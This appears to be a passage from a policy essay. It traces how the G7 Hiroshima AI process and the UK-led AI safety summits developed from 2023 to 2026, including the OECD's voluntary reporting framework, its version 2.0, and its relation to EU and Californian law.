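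Behr worried about duplication, and the results are mixed on that point. The Declaration added little to what G7 members had already said to each other, but it brought in China and a number of developing countries. Government testing was new, and none of the G7's 2023 texts provided for it. A G7 working group could perhaps have arranged it, though, since the main companies and most of the governments concerned were within its reach.

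### London and Washington

The sharpest competition that week was between Britain and the United States, and it had little to do with the Hiroshima process. On 26 October Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, and on 1 November, the first day of his summit, the United States announced its own. Harris gave a speech on American AI policy at the US embassy in London rather than at Bletchley, to get more press attention, according to Bloomberg. She also criticised the summit's focus on extreme risks. If a faulty algorithm removed an elderly person from a healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

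Menon told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive. Raimondo told delegates that countries had to find global solutions together, but also that "we will compete as nations".

Both governments played this down. A British official said that Washington had told London about its institute months before and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". These officials had the most reason to deny a quarrel, but the institutes did have different jobs. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the American one would turn an existing risk framework into technical guidance for federal agencies, while the British one would do research and test the newest models. The episode better illustrates the limits on British leadership when most of the big AI companies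 were American. Bloomberg had already interpreted Sunak's request in June for Biden's backing as a sign of Britain's junior status.

### Tokyo and Brussels

The public record contains no first-hand evidence of friction between London and Tokyo over the two efforts. Japanese ministers and officials consistently described them as compatible. In a video message to the follow-up summit in Seoul, Kishida called the summit's work and the Hiroshima process mutually complementary (Kishida, 2024, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言*). Diplomats say such things whether or not they mean them, so private irritation is possible.

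Sunak and Brussels openly disagreed about AI law. Sunak had said shortly before the summit that governments "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate". At Bletchley, von der Leyen (2023) argued for "binding principled rules" and for public authorities with powers to intervene as a backstop to self-regulation. She called these "the guardrails", a word that she and Sunak had both used in Hiroshima. She said the debate in the G7 process had made it clearer what was needed, and reminded her hosts that she had already thought of a scientific body for AI like the UN's climate panel, which was also Sunak's model for his report. But she offered the new British and American institutes cooperation with a future European AI office. According to Kluckert, the EU had also collected its members' positions on Sunak's Declaration and negotiated for them.

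The nearest thing to a first-hand complaint came at a Bundestag hearing on 15 November, when Tobias Bacherle, a Green MP, listed the G7 process and a UN internet forum and remarked that Britain had now opened yet another party. He asked what all these summits were for. Anna Christmann, speaking for the economy ministry, replied that for the moment they still complemented one another very well but would have to produce something more concrete. Kluckert welcomed the British initiative and told the MPs that Germany had started the Hiroshima process, though Kishida had claimed credit for that a month earlier.

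## What became of the two efforts, 2024 to 2026

At an OECD ministerial meeting in early May 2024, Kishida extended the Hiroshima process beyond the G7 by launching the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the G7 texts. It began with 49 countries and regions and had 66 by March 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that belongs to a companion body for companies and other organisations. Britain had argued for a separate summit partly on the grounds that the existing talks were for advanced economies. The Friends Group weakened that argument, although its new members were supporting texts that the G7 had already finished.

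Later that month Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley. The leaders met online on 21 May, and Kishida sent a video message because he could not join live. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, Kishida (2024) pointed out that everyone represented at the session had also joined the Friends Group. He considered the two efforts complementary because he thought developers would not apply the G7 Code widely without deeper international discussion of AI safety. On that view, Sunak's summits were useful partly because they helped the Japanese project.

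The leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit was close to a G7 meeting. South Korea and Singapore were the only governments attending from outside the G7 and the EU, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* identified two substantive results. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own AI safety institutes, and ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent for such institutes to work as a network. The hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Critics complained that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS thought the criticism had merit.

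Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set in it its own threshold for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Under the G7 Code, developers should not deploy systems that pose substantial risks either, but the Code includes no commitment to define in advance which risks are substantial.

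Sunak lost the general election on 4 July 2024 and left office the next day. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and said he would give the earnings to charity. Both companies report under the Hiroshima scheme, so he has had a professional interest in AI governance when speaking about it since then.

### How the Reporting Framework works

In 2024, under the Italian presidency, G7 members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and launched the Reporting Framework in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit, the third in the series Sunak began.

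*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could report if it was based in a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or in another place that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Each organisation answered 39 questions in seven sections, which together cover the Code's 11 actions.

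Some questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open-ended. One asks how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, for example by red-teaming. An organisation could answer in a paragraph or in ten pages. Another question, about whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, needs only a yes or no.

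The OECD publishes the answers in full. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each organisation to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and to report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are right.

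Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the form appear under a "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The original Code had no such list. The OECD can remove an organisation whose actions contradict the report it submitted, but OECD staff do not verify the reports, so someone else would presumably have to notice the contradiction first.

### The first round

Published counts for the first round vary because reports kept arriving. The OECD's list shows 19 reports by 23 April 2025, a twentieth on 28 May, four more in October and November, and a twenty-fifth on 29 December. The OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20. A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number analysed as 25, which seems to be a mistake, since five of those reports arrived after September.

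The first 19 organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They also included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, nine were Japanese and seven American. None was British, French or Italian.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating their systems and paid more attention to risks to society. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them. Low adoption is hard to call a breach of the Code, which asks for marking only where it is technically feasible.

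The reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers, and several marked questions as not applicable. A customer choosing between two suppliers could easily compare one company's general policy with another's account of a single product.

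The OECD found that participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports because it could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that leaves it out. But without ranking or verification, a careful report earns a company little more credit than a vague one. Several participants said that writing the report had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

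### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised form in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) now distinguishes between developers of models, developers of applications and organisations that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for explanation, which makes it possible to count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD estimated that the pilot form took about three to four hours to complete. It particularly wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part.

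The new form also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), it includes questions about systemic risks too, with indicative thresholds for them. The first version left each organisation to explain how it defined and classified risks.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the launch. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under it. Anthropic was not on the May list of pledges but has reported since, and Google appears to have done so too. Microsoft and OpenAI, which had pledged, have also reported. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral pledged but were not among the 35. Amazon and SoftBank reported in 2025, but those reports are now more than a year old, and the OECD can remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand for that reason.

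Ten of the 35 reports are from France, which had none in 2025 and took over the G7 presidency in 2026. Encouragement from the French government probably contributed. No British organisation is listed in either year, although Britain was one of the governments that agreed the Code. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would presumably be counted under its American parent.

The OECD has not published its full review of the new reports. It originally asked for submissions by 1 September but now plans to include those that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its post *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November. The post introduced a series on the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

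The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That is a low number given that an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. Such figures would have been hard to produce from the first round's essays, but they are still based on what organisations wrote about themselves.

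### A report that names no risks

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified a more basic weakness in October 2026. Version 2.0 has no question about which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which of its safeguards deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe its committees, tests and review procedures without naming any of the risks.

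They had reason to think companies would use such freedom. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and found none for 32 of the top 100. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. In an exploratory analysis, 71 of the top 100 reported some safeguards but rarely tied them to a particular risk.

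The study does not show that Hiroshima reports have the same gaps, because it did not assess them as a group. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies. Saeri and colleagues credited version 2.0 with some progress, because its tick-box answers refer to specific areas of risk and one question invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. They also want organisations to be required to link each risk to its remedy. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already requires organisations to list every control and justify including or excluding it, so the request does not seem unreasonable.

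### The Bletchley line after Sunak

The AI Safety Institute that Sunak founded outlasted his government. In February 2025 his successor's ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. This remit was narrower than the word "safety" suggested, but fairly close to the misuse risks that British officials had chosen to focus on at Bletchley.

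The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has also become a regular publication, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim edition came out for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates between them. The *Second Key Update* (2025) dealt with technical safeguards and risk management. Its advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The OECD, which runs the Hiroshima questionnaire, therefore also advises on the main scientific product of Sunak's summit. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

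The summits moved away from safety. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics at the AI Action Summit in Paris. When that summit ended in February 2025, Britain, which had begun the series 15 months earlier, declined to sign the closing statement, as did the United States. The British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

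India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The OECD and Japan's communications ministry promoted the Hiroshima questionnaire there in a session they hosted with Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Japan had done much the same at Bletchley and Seoul. By this stage it is hard to see the two efforts as competitors, since Hiroshima's backers were using the other effort's summits to find participants.

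### The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026

G7 leaders kept the Hiroshima process going but gave more attention to getting businesses to use AI. At Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June 2025, they issued a statement, *AI for Prosperity*, and launched an AI Adoption Roadmap. They said they would "leverage the outcomes" of the Hiroshima process to build trust, as quoted by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The G7 had presented the Code in 2023 mainly as a way to manage risk, and the leaders were now also treating it as a way to reassure customers. In December 2025 their ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

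The G7 kept the scheme voluntary, although the centre had urged its leaders before the Kananaskis summit to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The centre argued that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights.

France hosted the 2026 summit at Evian in June. Version 2.0 had been introduced in Paris a few weeks earlier, also under the French presidency, and its new questions on agents reflected concerns that spring. *G7 France*, a collection prepared for the Evian summit, included a warning that there were no agreed international standards for evaluating the safety of agents before release. A questionnaire cannot set such standards, but the answers can show what organisations are doing in their absence.

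### A voluntary code beside binding law

The EU and California now have laws in force for the most capable models, which neither had when the G7 leaders published the Code. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which does not make those reports public.

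The EU's duties overlap a good deal with the Hiroshima questions. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, writing in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, reported that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that the EU's rules also cover. Of that 80%, they judged 58% to have strong or partial alignment, so the figure for the whole questionnaire is a little under half. They see this as good news for companies, which can reuse evidence they have already prepared for Brussels. The influence was visible even in the first round, when reporting organisations emphasised EU legislation as a guide to how they governed AI, according to Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*

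A Hiroshima report from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI adds fairly little, because regulators can already require the most important information and Californian law makes some of it public. The report does put a company's practices in one place, in a format that people in other countries can compare, which is of some use to a government in the Friends Group that has no regulator of its own for advanced AI. But an outsider who doubts an answer can't check it through the OECD.

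Saeri and colleagues think voluntary reporting could lead to stronger requirements, as it did with climate reporting. Companies first disclosed their emissions haphazardly, then against a common framework, and later because the law required it. They cite research which found that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once reporting became compulsory. That result is evidence for compulsory disclosure, but reporting under the Hiroshima scheme is voluntary.

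The case for the questionnaire is stronger for organisations that do not build frontier models. RATP, the Paris transport operator, reported in 2026, as did a recruitment marketplace and several small firms. The AI Act does not require companies like these to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. RATP's report gives passengers and researchers an account of its practices that the Act would not have required.
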